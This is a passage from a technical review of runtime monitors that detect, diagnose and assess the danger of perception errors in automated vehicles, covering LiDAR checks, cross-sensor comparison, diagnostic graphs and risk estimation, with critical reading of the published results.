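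The monitor arranges the points in a grid like an image, with one row per laser beam. It works up each column from the lowest beam, measuring the incline from one point to the next. On a road, the next point might be 2 metres further away and 5 centimetres higher, an incline of 1.4 degrees. On the back of a car, it might be 10 centimetres further away and 20 centimetres higher, an incline of 63 degrees. Inclines up to 5 degrees count as road. Where the incline becomes steeper, the monitor uses the height of the last road point as the height of the surface. It then gives each point an obstacle score between 0 and 1. Points on the road or above the car's clearance height get 0, points clearly between the two get 1, and doubtful cases are scored by their incline.

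Two neural networks help with these doubtful points. One estimates from the LiDAR scan which patches of ground are occupied, and the other labels the pixels of the camera image as road, car and so on. The monitor keeps a point if

- its obstacle score is above 0.9, whatever the networks output, or
- its obstacle score is above 0.5 and one network is confident, or both are moderately so.

This order is safer because a network can add a doubtful point but can't remove one that the geometric rule clearly classifies as an obstacle. Gaps in the networks' training data therefore can't make the monitor miss a prominent obstacle. Finally, the monitor marks the remaining points on a map of the ground and compares it with the detector's list.

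Buerkle and colleagues tested this on the Lyft driving dataset with PointPillars as the main detector. They counted 3,046 objects on the road within 36 metres ahead and 8.5 metres to the side. A false alarm in this table is a reported object or occupied patch where the labels show nothing.

| System | Objects missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| PointPillars, confidence threshold 0.5 | 90 | 9 |
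| PointPillars, confidence threshold 0.1 | 18 | 224 |
| Geometric rule, sensitive setting | 4 | 539 |
| Geometric rule, strict setting | 15 | 41 |
| Strict rule and occupancy network | 9 | 41 |
| Strict rule and both networks | 4 | 59 |
| PointPillars (0.5) and full monitor | 4 | 62 |

The filters cut false alarms to about a ninth of the sensitive rule's, and the full monitor still misses as few objects as that rule does. Lowering PointPillars' own threshold doesn't achieve this. At a threshold of 0.3, PointPillars still missed a cyclist in plain view.

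All four remaining misses were vehicles heavily obscured by another car closer to the test car. The monitor had detected the closer car every time, so the researchers consider these misses harmless. The false alarms came from overhanging branches, spray behind a car on a wet road, and roadside plants where the map was inaccurate.

Buerkle and colleagues report a false-alarm rate below 2%, but this is the share of the monitor's reports that were wrong (59 of 3,101), not the share of error-free frames that triggered an alarm. They give no rate per frame, so it is hard to tell how often the car would brake for a branch. The test was also lenient, because it counted an object as found if a single occupied cell touched the object's box. The test frames came from the same scenes as the training frames, which probably helped both PointPillars and the occupancy network, though not the geometric rule.

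### Checking position and speed

A detector can also find an object but put it in the wrong place. *Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving* (Buerkle, Geissler and colleagues, 2021) describes an earlier, lighter monitor for such errors. It was designed to catch position errors of about 1 metre, enough to put a pedestrian on the pavement instead of the road, and speed errors of about 3 metres per second, the typical difference between a standing and a moving pedestrian.

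For position, the monitor divides an area of 100 by 100 metres into cells and marks those that contain LiDAR points from obstacles. A marked cell outside every reported object is a conflict. The smallest position error it is certain to notice is

√2 × (cell size + safety margin) + an allowance for measurement noise

With cells of 0.5 metres and a margin of 0.1 metres, the first part is 0.85 metres. Most errors show up at smaller distances, and in simulation the monitor caught more than 90% of constant errors of 0.7 metres. The monitor works reliably only when the detector reports an object as too far away. An object reported as too close may still cover its own LiDAR points, but the researchers argue that this error only makes the car more cautious.

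For speed, the monitor checks whether an object's motion is physically possible. Suppose the reported speed jumps between two frames 0.1 seconds apart. If no road user can accelerate by more than 7 metres per second squared, and each speed measurement is uncertain by 1 metre per second, the smallest jump it can detect is

7 × 0.1 + √2 × 1 ≈ 2.1 metres per second

A constant error in an object's reported speed causes no jump, so the monitor can detect it only when the object doesn't arrive where that speed would have taken it. This worked reliably only for errors above 6 metres per second, twice the intended limit. A car reported at 50 km/h but actually travelling at 35, an error of about 4 metres per second, would probably pass the check.

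The monitor took about 30 milliseconds per frame on a small processor of a type that manufacturers can certify for safety functions. It rarely raised false alarms, but the researchers tested it on perfect object lists to which they had added artificial errors, which is easier than judging a real detector. They also assumed that points on the road surface could be removed beforehand. The geometric rule of 2022 was designed to remove those points, so the two monitors complement each other, with one checking whether something is there and the other checking where it is and how fast it moves.

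### Learned regions and changing labels

*Monitoring Object Detection Abnormalities via Data-Label and Post-Algorithm Abstractions* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) describes a monitor that checks detections against human labels instead of a second sensor. The researchers divided images from the KITTI driving dataset into 54 regions and recorded which classes of object the human labels placed in each region, and at what sizes. If the detector reports a van smaller than any labeled in that region, the monitor raises an alarm. It did this when the detector mistook a traffic light for a van.

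A second check tracks objects from frame to frame while ignoring their class, then compares the classes. It raises an alarm if an object labelled a truck in one frame is labelled a tram in the next, or if an object vanishes in the middle of the image. When the researchers planted errors in correct labels, the check found all 180 changes of class, 109 of 112 vanished objects, 47 of 50 wrong sizes and 27 of 34 wrong locations. On the real output of Faster R-CNN in five scenes, 685 of 786 alarms were justified. The researchers reviewed only the alarms, so the number of missed errors is unknown.

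Most of the useful alarms on real output were for objects that vanished or changed class, and only four were for location. The location check could also lead a car to ignore a real pedestrian on a motorway. The labels show no pedestrians in that region, so the detection would raise an alarm, and a car that discarded detections for this reason would lose a correct and vital one.

### When both channels miss the same object

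All these comparisons miss errors that appear in both sources. If dense fog blinds two sensors, or a parked van hides a child from both, both sensors' data show a clear road and the check raises no alarm.

The 2022 LiDAR monitor may be an example of shared failure. Combined with PointPillars, it missed four objects at every confidence threshold. At the lowest threshold, PointPillars alone missed 18 of 3,046 objects. If the two had failed independently, the expected number of shared misses would have been 18 × 4 ÷ 3,046, or about 0.02. Both may have missed the same four hidden vehicles, or PointPillars may have found some of them and the monitor, which can delete detections that lack LiDAR points, removed them. Either explanation raises doubts about how well the combination detects heavily hidden objects.

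Figures from *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Jaber and colleagues, 2026) allow a much larger test. The researchers ran a camera detector and a LiDAR detector separately on nuScenes and recorded which of them found each of 187,544 labelled objects. They wanted to improve sensor fusion, but their counts also show how many misses could be revealed by comparing the two detectors' results.

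| Distance | Missed by camera | Of these, found by LiDAR | Missed by LiDAR | Of these, found by camera | Missed by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10 m | 18.7% | 72% | 15.6% | 67% | 5.2% |
| 10–30 m | 42.5% | 54% | 31.0% | 36% | 19.7% |
| 30–50 m | 62.1% | 43% | 42.9% | 18% | 35.2% |
| Over 50 m | 77.1% | 24% | 62.1% | 6% | 58.3% |
| All | 53.6% | 42% | 39.8% | 22% | 31.2% |

Within 10 metres, the camera and LiDAR detectors each detect about two thirds or more of the objects the other misses. Between 10 and 30 metres, where a car in town still has time to brake, the camera detects only about a third of the objects LiDAR misses. Across all distances, both detectors missed 37.1% of pedestrians.

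A practical monitor would have lower miss rates than these. A detection had to overlap the labelled box by more than 0.3 as seen from above, so a pedestrian placed 35 centimetres to one side could count as missed. A monitor with a looser overlap requirement would find more matches, and better detectors would leave fewer shared misses. Cao and colleagues didn't count false detections or separate the results by weather, so the table doesn't show how often false alarms would occur or how fog would affect the miss rates.

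How much shared failures matter depends on their correlation. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, give an approximation for two channels that each fail with a small probability *p*, where ρ is the correlation between their failures:

probability that both fail ≈ ρ × p + p²

Suppose each channel fails once in 10,000 frames. If the failures are independent, the two channels fail together once in 100 million frames. With a correlation of only 0.01, they fail together about once in a million frames, so the second channel makes the system 100 times safer instead of 10,000 times safer.

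Real correlations seem to be much higher. The figures from Cao and colleagues imply a correlation of about 0.40 over all distances, computed with the exact formula because the miss rates are large. This is partly because distant objects are hard for both sensors, and within 10 metres the correlation is about 0.16. Gottschalk and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.71 between pairs of small networks trained on the same examples to classify handwritten letters, and about 0.58 when the examples differed. Changing the networks' architecture made almost no difference. Giving the networks different views of a 3D digit helped more, but the failures were still not independent. These are toy problems, but the results are a reason not to assume that two networks fail independently just because different teams built them.

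### Different physics and its price

The usual approach is to combine sensors that work on different physical principles. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) note that radar works well in bad weather but can be confused by metal objects, while cameras are affected by bad weather but not by metal. They expect even cameras and LiDAR to fail differently in fog, because the camera may miss an object while the LiDAR detects a false one from light reflected by droplets.

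This is only partly convincing. Fog also weakens the laser pulses, as Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026) note in *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*, so the LiDAR can miss the real object too. A ghost detection would also raise an alarm in the wrong place.

Radar is better for cross-checking in fog, but it detects much less. According to *TransCAR* (2023), the radar in the nuScenes training data missed 36% of cars and 78% of pedestrians. If a camera correctly found 100 typical pedestrians, a monitor that required confirmation from this radar would wrongly flag about 78 of them. The radar's narrow vertical field of view and wide beams largely cause these misses, so a newer radar might do better.

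Designers also have to keep the channels independent of each other. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) argues that combining camera, radar and LiDAR into one model of the world gives overlapping views but no independence, and proposes separate subsystems instead. Separate subsystems need more computing, and Buerkle and colleagues warned in 2021 that the weakest channel often determines how the whole system behaves. Gottschalk and colleagues calculate that showing that the channels are sufficiently uncorrelated takes about as much data as testing the complete system directly.

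Researchers have published few error rates for recent monitors of this kind. In *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026), Aslam, Habib and colleagues describe a monitor they installed in a Volkswagen ID.3. It computes a zone around the car from the car's speed, steering angle and braking distance. For every object in that zone, it compares the class, distance and size reported by a camera network and a LiDAR network. In a car park, the researchers put a box with a picture of a car on it in the ID.3's path. The camera network classified the box as a truck, the LiDAR network assigned it no vehicle class, and the car made an emergency stop. One successful staged test isn't enough to estimate how often the monitor misses errors or raises false alarms, and the researchers plan quantitative tests on public roads.

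One design requires a majority of channels to confirm each object, but its test car had only two channels, so there was no majority when they disagreed. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026) likewise notes that a disagreement between camera and radar shows that something is wrong, but not always which sensor is at fault. Finding the faulty sensor then requires diagnosis.

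*Physics-Based Plausibility Assessment of AI-Predicted Vehicle Parameters for Automotive Radar* (2026) describes a more detailed radar check. It calculates which radar reflections a vehicle should produce, given the position, size and heading that a network has predicted for it. It then measures how far the observed reflections would have to move to match them. This can expose a predicted vehicle that is misplaced or doesn't exist, but not a vehicle the network missed, because the check needs a prediction to start from.

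Possenti and colleagues have released software that adds 94 kinds of fault, at four levels of severity, to recorded camera, LiDAR and radar data. Developers could use it to degrade two sensors at once and count the frames with perception errors that a consistency monitor fails to flag. Most of these studies lack that count.

In fog, a car can also use a monitor that judges the camera image alone, without looking for disagreement between sensors or moments. When Aher tested one under artificial fog, its health score fell almost in step with the detector's mAP, with a correlation of 0.95. The monitor gave its warning half the severity scale before the detector failed. Such a monitor can't help with the child behind the van, because the image is clear even though the child is hidden.

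## Finding the faulty part of the pipeline and judging the danger

*Monitoring of Perception Systems* (Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone, 2022) combines the results of many checks to work out which part of the system is at fault when sensors disagree. It separates fault detection, which establishes that something is wrong, from fault identification, which determines the faulty part and the kind of error. If the monitor can establish that only the camera's list of objects is wrong, the car might continue slowly on LiDAR and radar. If the monitor detects a fault but can't identify it, the car has little choice but to stop. Identification also helps engineers decide what to improve and investigators reconstruct a crash.

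### From checks to a diagnostic graph

The method describes a perception system in four terms:

- A module is a program in the system, such as the camera detector, the LiDAR detector or the sensor fusion.
- An output is what a module produces, such as a list of obstacles.
- A failure mode is one particular way in which a module or an output can be wrong. For example, the camera's list may lack an obstacle.
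- A diagnostic test checks one or more outputs and returns "pass" or "fail". Its scope is the set of failure modes that it checks for.

The diagnostic graph links every test to the failure modes in its scope. It can also include prior knowledge, such as the rule that a module has failed if its output is wrong. The method doesn't need access to any module's internals, and it can use existing monitors as tests. For instance, an alarm from a monitor that reads the camera network's activations could count as a failed test with a single failure mode in its scope.

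Suppose the car is back in the shopping street with the van, the cyclist, the oncoming car and the half-hidden pedestrian. The LiDAR detector lists all four, but the camera detector misses the pedestrian. The fusion module uses the LiDAR result and also lists all four. Three tests compare the lengths of the lists.

| Test | Obstacles in each list | Result |
|---|---|---|
| LiDAR and camera | 4 and 3 | fail |
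| Camera and fused | 3 and 4 | fail |
| LiDAR and fused | 4 and 4 | pass |

The smallest explanation for all three results is a single fault in the camera's list. A fault in the LiDAR list alone would not explain the second failure, and a fault in the fused list alone would not explain the first.

Another possible explanation is that the LiDAR detector reported a pedestrian who doesn't exist and the fusion module copied the mistake. The three results would be the same, but the LiDAR and fusion lists would be wrong and the camera's would be right. A method that looks for the fewest faults would wrongly identify the camera as faulty, because it counts the LiDAR error and its copy as two faults. A diagnostic graph can include a relation between the fusion module and its inputs, but Antonante and colleagues don't list one for their main experiments.

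Now suppose the camera and the LiDAR both miss the pedestrian. All three lists contain the van, the cyclist and the oncoming car, so every test passes and the smallest explanation is that there is no fault.

### Three ways to infer the fault

A test result is more informative when the test is more reliable. Antonante and colleagues define three models of a test, which differ in what can happen when failure modes in its scope are active.

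| Model | None active | Some active | All active |
|---|---|---|---|
| OR | pass | fail | fail |
| Weak-OR | pass | fail | pass or fail |
| Weaker-OR | pass | pass or fail | pass or fail |

Weak-OR allows for two detectors making the same mistake. (The printed formula swaps "pass" and "fail", but the accompanying text makes the meaning clear.) Under Weaker-OR, a failed test proves that there is a fault, but a test can pass whether or not there is one.

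**The smallest set of faults.** Each failure mode *i* gets a variable fᵢ, which is 1 if the failure mode is active and 0 if not. A solver then minimises

f₁ + f₂ + … + f_N

under two conditions. Every failed test must have at least one active failure mode in its scope, and every wrong output must come from a module that has failed. This is the version for Weaker-OR tests, so passed tests play no part in it.

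**A factor graph.** Real tests sometimes miss faults or raise false alarms, so this method works with probabilities. It looks for the set of faults that maximises

P(faults) × P(result of test 1 | faults) × P(result of test 2 | faults) × …

For each test, the method can use a model called Noisy-OR. If dᵢ is the probability that the test notices failure mode *i* and aᵢ the probability that it raises a false alarm about it, the probability of a pass is the product of

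- 1 − dᵢ for every active failure mode in the scope, and
- 1 − aᵢ for every inactive one.

A training procedure sets the numbers in the graph from labelled examples. For the shopping street, we assume that *d* is 0.9 and *a* is 0.02 for every list, that the camera's list is wrong 10% of the time, and that the other two lists are each wrong 5% of the time. The table gives the probability of each explanation for the three results above, and then for a case in which only the LiDAR–camera test fails.

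| Explanation | Both camera tests fail | Only the LiDAR–camera test fails |
|---|---|---|
| No fault | 1.7% | 72.3% |
| Camera list wrong | 96.7% | 18.7% |
| LiDAR list wrong | 0.2% | 8.8% |
| Anything else | 1.4% | 0.2% |

If two tests fail, the factor graph identifies the camera as faulty, as the smallest-set method does. If only one fails, the factor graph classifies the failure as a false alarm, while the smallest-set method always attributes it to a fault. The factor graph is therefore less prone to false alarms but more likely to miss a real error.

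Noisy-OR handles shared misses badly. If the camera and LiDAR lists are both wrong, the model gives the test comparing them only a 1% chance of passing (0.1 × 0.1). But if both lists lack the same pedestrian, the test is certain to pass. The model therefore treats a passed test as strong evidence that the lists are not both wrong, even though the test cannot detect a shared miss. A factor graph can instead hold a full table of probabilities for each test, which could represent shared misses if the training examples contained enough of them.

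One method uses a **graph neural network** in which every failure mode and every test result is a node, with links between nodes that belong to the same test. A test's node starts with the test's result, and a failure mode's node starts with how often that failure occurred in the training data. Over several rounds, each node updates its numbers using those of its neighbours. A final layer then classifies each failure mode as active or inactive. The network learns the whole task from examples, without an explicit model of how tests fail.

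### How many faults the tests can tell apart

A system's tests can distinguish only a limited number of simultaneous faults. Antonante and colleagues call a diagnostic graph κ-diagnosable if its test results are always enough to identify every active failure mode when no more than κ are active.

The idea comes from work in the 1960s on computers with several processors that test one another. *Monitoring and Diagnosability of Perception Systems* (Antonante, Spivak and Carlone, 2020), which describes an earlier version of the project, explains it with five processors in a ring, each testing the next. Working processors judge correctly, and faulty ones may give any answer. If only processor 1 is faulty, processor 5 reports it and the other working processors report no faults. But if processor 2 is also faulty, processor 1, its only tester, may wrongly pass it. The results can then look the same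 with one fault as with two, so the ring is only 1-diagnosable.

For perception, the 2022 study gives conditions that apply if all tests follow the Weak-OR model and each has exactly two failure modes in its scope. A graph with N failure modes is κ-diagnosable if

1. κ is at most (N − 1) ÷ 2,
2. every failure mode is in the scope of at least κ tests, and
3. for every whole number *q* from 0 to κ − 1, any group of N − 2κ + *q* failure modes shares tests with more than *q* failure modes outside the group.

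The three obstacle lists in the shopping street meet these conditions for κ = 1. The guarantee covers a single wrong list, but not the LiDAR error that the fusion module copied, because that error makes two lists wrong. Adding tests between successive moments can raise a system's diagnosability and never lowers it.

On an artificial 4-diagnosable graph with ten failure modes, the smallest-set method made no mistakes as long as fewer than four faults were active. For the real driving software that Antonante and colleagues tested next, κ would be 5 with OR tests and 3 with Weak-OR tests, but it is 0 with Weaker-OR tests because those tests may all pass despite a fault. Their smallest-set method assumed Weaker-OR tests, so the guarantee did not apply to it. Even the Weak-OR limit of 3 would be exceeded if every sensor missed a pedestrian, because the camera, LiDAR, radar and fused lists would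 all be wrong, making four faults.

### Eight minutes of simulated driving

Antonante and colleagues tested their methods on Apollo, an open-source driving system from the Chinese company Baidu, in the LGSVL simulator. The simulated car had a LiDAR, a radar and a front camera for detecting obstacles. They monitored four modules, one detector for each sensor and the fusion module. Each module had one failure mode, and each of the four obstacle lists had three:

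- misdetection, meaning a missing or invented obstacle
- a position error of more than 2.5 metres
- a wrong class

There are 16 failure modes in total. Each of the six pairs of lists had three tests, 18 in all, which checked for the three kinds of error in the area that both sources covered.

The ten scenarios included a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked truck, an overturned truck, a stopped car that becomes visible only when the car in front changes lane, a cyclist at a junction and two turkeys on the road. The researchers varied the time of day and added rain and fog. They ran the tests every 0.3 seconds and collected 1,650 sets of results from about eight minutes of driving. They used 80% for training, 10% for validation and 10% (165 sets) for the final test.

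Two simple baselines used the same tests. When a test failed, the first baseline marked every failure mode in that test's scope as active. The second attributed the failure to the less reliable of the two sources, using a fixed ranking (from most to least reliable, radar, fusion module, LiDAR and camera). The table gives the share of failure modes that each method judged correctly and its average running time.

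| Method | All 16 | 12 for outputs | 4 for modules | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factor graph | 93.3% | 96.7% | 83.0% | 0.8 ms |
| Best graph neural network | 92.8% | 96.5% | 82.0% | 0.6 ms |
| Smallest set | 91.1% | 93.7% | 83.2% | 3.3 ms |
| Blame the less reliable source | 92.4% | 94.6% | 85.6% | 0.1 ms |
| Blame everything in scope | 84.8% | 89.1% | 72.1% | 0.1 ms |

The study's text gives 96.7% as the factor graph's overall accuracy, but this figure covers only the outputs. Across all 16 failure modes, the factor graph is less than one percentage point more accurate than the fixed order of blame. All the methods are fast enough for a car. One of the four neural network designs took about 20 milliseconds, and the other three took 5 milliseconds or less.

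These accuracies look high partly because most failure modes are inactive most of the time. For the outputs, the factor graph had a precision of 85.2% and a recall of 67.1%. Together with its accuracy, these figures imply that 146 of the 1,980 output failure modes in the test were active, and that the factor graph identified 98 of them, missed 48 and wrongly reported 17. A monitor that never reported a fault would have been right 92.6% of the time, better than blaming everything in scope and only slightly worse than the smallest-set method. The factor graph is clearly more accurate than such a monitor, but it still misses a third of the errors in the obstacle lists.

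The simple methods are at least as good as the factor graph at detecting whether there is a fault. Both baselines and the smallest-set method correctly reported whether any output was faulty in 89.1% of cases, and the factor graph did so in 88.5%. When the test was whether any module was faulty, the factor graph was right in only 64.8% of cases, while the other three were right in 89.1%. Antonante and colleagues recommend the factor graph for identifying faults and a simple rule for detecting them.

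Using two consecutive sets of results hardly changed the factor graph's overall accuracy, which rose to 93.6%, but it raised the best precision for outputs from about 90% to 97%.

The tests can misclassify a missed obstacle as a misplaced one. The misdetection test compares only the number of obstacles in two lists. If the camera misses a pedestrian but reports a post that isn't there further along the pavement, the numbers match and the test passes. The position test would then probably pair the pedestrian with the post and report a wrong position. The evaluation would count this diagnosis as correct because its reference answers were derived from the simulator's data using the same comparisons.

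### What the probabilistic guarantee covers

The guarantee based on κ is of little use when any test can give a wrong result by chance. The researchers therefore add a limit on the average number of mistakes. If a method makes *m* mistakes per set of results on W test sets, then with probability 1 − δ its long-run average is at most

m + N × √(ln(2 ÷ δ) ÷ (2W))

The factor graph made 65 mistakes about outputs in 165 test sets, or 0.39 per set. With N = 12 and 95% confidence, the second term of the limit is 1.27, so the limit is about 1.7 mistakes per set. The researchers state that most methods will, with high probability, make fewer than one mistake. For the outputs, a limit below one would require more than 700 test sets at 95% confidence, so they probably used more data than the 165 sets or accepted a lower confidence.

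The limit also assumes that the test sets are independent and come from the same distribution as future driving. Results collected 0.3 seconds apart in the same scenario are far from independent, and the ten scenarios contain many more emergencies than ordinary driving does. Even when both assumptions hold, the limit applies to the average over many moments, so it doesn't guarantee that the monitor will notice any particular missed pedestrian.

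### Seven seconds before the deer

In a further scenario, which the researchers did not use for training, a deer crosses the road. The radar detects it and the camera doesn't, so their test fails and the factor graph correctly blames the camera. This first alarm came 7.19 seconds before the collision. The car was travelling at 8.43 metres per second just before the impact, and with a deceleration of 6 metres per second squared it would have needed

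8.43 ÷ 6 ≈ 1.4 seconds

to stop. It hit the deer because the monitor only diagnoses faults and Apollo did not respond to the alarm.

The alarm also stopped for a while as the car came closer. The deer had left the radar's field of view and entered the LiDAR's, but both the LiDAR and camera detectors missed it, so no remaining pair of lists disagreed. A car that resumed normal driving whenever the alarm ended would have sped up again towards the deer. The researchers suggest a test that takes into account that an obstacle rarely vanishes just because it has left a sensor's view.

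In ten runs of the scenario in different light and weather, the monitor raised its first alarm an average of 7.54 seconds before the collision and raised no false alarms. But ten runs of one scenario are too few to estimate how often it would raise false alarms in daily traffic.

Using a simulator limits the conclusions in other ways too. Apollo's camera detector was trained on real photographs but tested on rendered images, which may cause different mistakes than real streets do. How often two sensors miss the same object in simulated fog depends on how the simulator models fog, and the tests cannot find these shared misses. The simulated radar may also be better than a real one. With the nuScenes radar, which missed most pedestrians, the tests would fail constantly near any pavement. Antonante and colleagues planned to test on real recordings next.

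### When an error matters

A correct diagnosis does not tell the car whether it has to brake. Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues (2022), in *MTBF Model for AVs*, call a perception error safety-relevant only if it changes the planner's safety decision. For a car following another, an error that makes the situation look too safe is relevant if

perceived distance > required safe distance > real distance

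Suppose the minimum safe distance is 40 metres and the real distance is 35. If a detector reports 45 metres, the planner wrongly treats the distance as safe. A report of 38 metres is also wrong, but it doesn't change the result because it is still below 40. A missed object counts as infinitely far away.

To estimate how often such errors cause collisions, Oboril and colleagues multiply the rate of errors by the probability that the car is in a situation where an error would cause a crash. Using recordings of German motorway traffic, they calculate that the error rate must be below 10⁻⁵ for the car to average one million hours between collisions. Human drivers have a severe accident about once every 100,000 hours. The multiplication assumes that errors are no more common in dangerous situations than elsewhere, which is doubtful because fog and crowded streets make both more likely.

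The same analysis also found that braking hard for one second at 130 km/h because of an object that doesn't exist leads to a severe rear-end collision only if the car behind is less than 20 metres away. Missed objects are therefore a greater danger than false alarms in this motorway setting.

### Estimating the danger of a particular fault

Antonante, Veer and colleagues (2023), in *Task-Aware Risk Estimation of Perception Failures for Autonomous Vehicles*, estimate the danger while the car drives. Their method has three steps:

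1. A monitor, such as the diagnostic graph, identifies the fault.
2. A generator builds plausible versions of the true scene. If the radar reports an obstacle that the camera missed, for example, the generator adds an obstacle at that position. Because the radar can't tell what it is, some versions contain a car and others a pedestrian.
3. A prediction network samples how the other road users might move, both in the scene as perceived and in the plausible ones. A cost function rates how dangerous each of these futures is for the path that the car has planned.

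Let A be the cost in the perceived scene and B the cost in a plausible scene. The relative risk is

R = P(B > θ | A ≤ θ)

which is the probability that the plausible scene is dangerous given that the perceived one is not. The threshold θ adapts to the situation. It is the cost that a share *p* of the futures in the perceived scene do not exceed, for example 95% of them. A car in dense traffic therefore doesn't raise an alarm just because dense traffic is risky. It does so only if the fault hides additional risk.

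The computer samples A and B separately, so it can't observe how they vary together. The researchers use the theory of copulas, functions that describe how random variables depend on each other, to find the lowest value that R can have. If *v* is the share of futures in the plausible scenes with a cost of at most θ, then

R ≥ 1 − min(p, v) ÷ p

The method raises an alarm if this lower limit exceeds 0.9. To allow for sampling error with 1,000 samples and 90% confidence, it first adds about 0.04 to *v*. (It also raises θ slightly, which the next example ignores.)

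In the shopping street, suppose the monitor has found that the camera missed a pedestrian, and *p* is 0.95.

| Plausible scene | v | v with allowance | Lower limit of R | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The pedestrian steps into the lane | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.93 | yes |
| The pedestrian stays on the far pavement | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0 | no |
| Either, with equal probability | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.45 | no |

The first two rows show the intended effect, since the same kind of error leads to braking in one case but not the other. The third row is worrying, because the car does nothing despite an even chance that a pedestrian will be in its way. With a limit of 0.9, the method reacts only when nearly all plausible futures are dangerous. A developer who expects uncertain diagnoses would need a much lower limit and would get more false alarms.

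### One hundred injected faults

The researchers tested the method on 100 scenarios of 20 seconds each from NuPlan, a collection of recorded drives that a simulator can replay and change. They inserted perception faults by hand: 35 missing obstacles, 30 invented ones, 30 errors in an object's speed, size or direction or in the state of a traffic light, and 5 errors in the car's own position. A collision followed in 24 of the scenarios.

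One baseline compared the predicted probability of a collision in the two scenes. The other, based on reachability analysis, assumed that all road users might steer towards each other. The counts in the table follow from the published rates.

| Method | Collisions predicted (of 24) | False alarms (of 76) | F1 | Average warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative risk, p = 0.90 | 23 | 19 | 0.70 | 5.3 s |
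| Relative risk, p = 0.95 | 23 | 11 | 0.79 | 5.2 s |
| Relative risk, p = 0.99 | 22 | 5 | 0.86 | 4.7 s |
| Collision probability above 0.99 | 22 | 57 | 0.43 | 4.3 s |
| Reachability | 23 | 71 | 0.39 | 7.1 s |

All the methods predict almost every collision, but the relative risk raises far fewer false alarms. The baselines react to any dangerous manoeuvre nearby, even one the car has perceived correctly. The best version gave a median warning of 3.0 seconds; the average was longer because of a few very early alarms. Each estimate took 0.29 seconds on a desktop computer, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 4 metres. Most of that time was spent predicting how other road users would move, and the researchers expect a faster prediction network to reduce it.

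The best version lacks the statistical guarantee that the study describes. With 1,000 samples and *p* = 0.99, the allowance for sampling error requires a cost that more than 100% of the sampled futures stay below. No such cost exists, so the lower limit of R is always zero and, by the published formula, the method would never raise an alarm. The software evidently handles this case differently. The guarantee would require about 15,000 samples. The study also compared the three values of *p* on the same 100 scenarios, so the F1 score of 0.86 is probably somewhat optimistic.

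A larger caveat is that the experiment used no real monitor. Antonante and colleagues made the plausible scenes by adding small random errors to the true scene, for example with a standard deviation of 20 centimetres in position. The risk estimator therefore always received a nearly correct diagnosis. The 2022 factor graph missed a third of the wrong outputs in its test, and missed faults never reach the risk estimator. The researchers left the complete system to future work, so it is unknown how well the three steps work together.

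### Combining signals from several stages

A perception error can show up later in the pipeline, for example as a sudden change in the planned path. *EvoEye* (Cheng, Briand and Xie, 2026) feeds a small neural network with messages from four stages of Apollo: the detected obstacles, their predicted paths, the car's planned path and the control commands. The network uses the latest five sets of messages, which cover a quarter of a second, to estimate the risk of a collision within the next 3 seconds, but it doesn't identify the faulty stage.

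The researchers ran Apollo with its complete perception software in the CARLA simulator, so that real perception errors could occur. They used two scenarios, a motorway where other cars cut in and a junction without a protected turn. They set the alarm threshold to give a 5% false-alarm rate on validation data.

| Result on new runs | Motorway | Junction |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.774 | 0.918 |
| Recall, dangerous frames | 48.9% | 64.8% |
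| Recall of the best other method | 11.1% | 35.0% |
| Collisions with at least one alarm | 25 of 25 | 98 of 99 |
| Median time from first alarm to collision | 4.2 s | 2.8 s |

The monitor takes only 2.5 milliseconds on an ordinary processor and recognises dangerous frames much better than the older methods. But the fourth row is not very informative, because the monitor also raised an alarm in most runs without a collision. Its precision per run was 37.3% on the motorway and 79.0% at the junction, which implies alarms in 42 of 50 harmless runs on the motorway and 26 of 33 at the junction. At 20 frames a second, even a 5% false-alarm rate means about one false alarm every second.

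The warning time of 4.2 seconds has a similar problem. Only frames within 3 seconds of a collision count as dangerous, so more than half of the first alarms on the motorway came in frames counted as safe. Some of these alarms may have been early signs of the coming crash, and others may have gone off by chance in a run that happened to end in a crash. When Cheng and colleagues required three alarms in a row, the monitor still caught every motorway collision, but precision rose only to 39.1%.

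EvoEye can also improve itself by finding simulated situations in which its predictions are wrong, running variations of them and retraining on the results. On dangerous moments that the monitor had previously missed, this raised F1 by up to 13.2 percentage points more than other ways of choosing new runs did. Both scenarios involve only other vehicles, so the monitor's response to a missed pedestrian is untested.

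*A Counterfactual Reasoning Framework for Fault Diagnosis in Robot Perception Systems* (Han, Taheri and colleagues, 2025) traces errors through several stages without adding sensors. The method predicts the results the reliability tests would give under each possible fault, compares them with the actual results and updates its estimate of which fault is present. An active version also considers which control inputs would best distinguish between the possible faults. For example, a robot might turn slightly because two faults that look alike from one angle could give different test results from another. A car in traffic would have much less freedom to move this way.

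Some combined monitors have run on real vehicles. *Modular Fault Diagnosis Framework for Complex Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024) describes automated shuttles whose monitor covers sensors, localisation, perception and planning. A dependency graph records which parts depend on which others. If localisation fails, the monitor reports an error there and sets the perception checks that depend on it to "ignore", so one fault doesn't set off a series of alarms. The researchers tested this by switching off or disturbing parts of the system. Their checks look for things like missing LiDAR data or a late obstacle map, so a map that arrives on time but omits a pedestrian could pass.

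Aslam and colleagues use two monitors in their Volkswagen ID.3. One compares the camera and LiDAR networks, and the other checks whether the camera image contains something unlike the training data. In a test of the second monitor, a person lay down in the car's path. The monitor flagged the unusual posture, and the car made an emergency stop and recorded the scene. The researchers retrained the perception network on this recording and repeated the test. This time the network recognised the person and the monitor raised no alarm. Both tests used the same setting, so they don't show whether the network would recognise someone else lying on another road.

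In the full design, the monitors' results would also determine how the car continues driving. If one network's output contradicts the others, the car would leave that output out of the sensor fusion. If the scene is unfamiliar, the car would switch to a simpler method that groups LiDAR points and classifies the groups by size and shape, without neural networks. The researchers tested each monitor separately but have not yet tested this switch.

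## Warnings that came late or never on public roads

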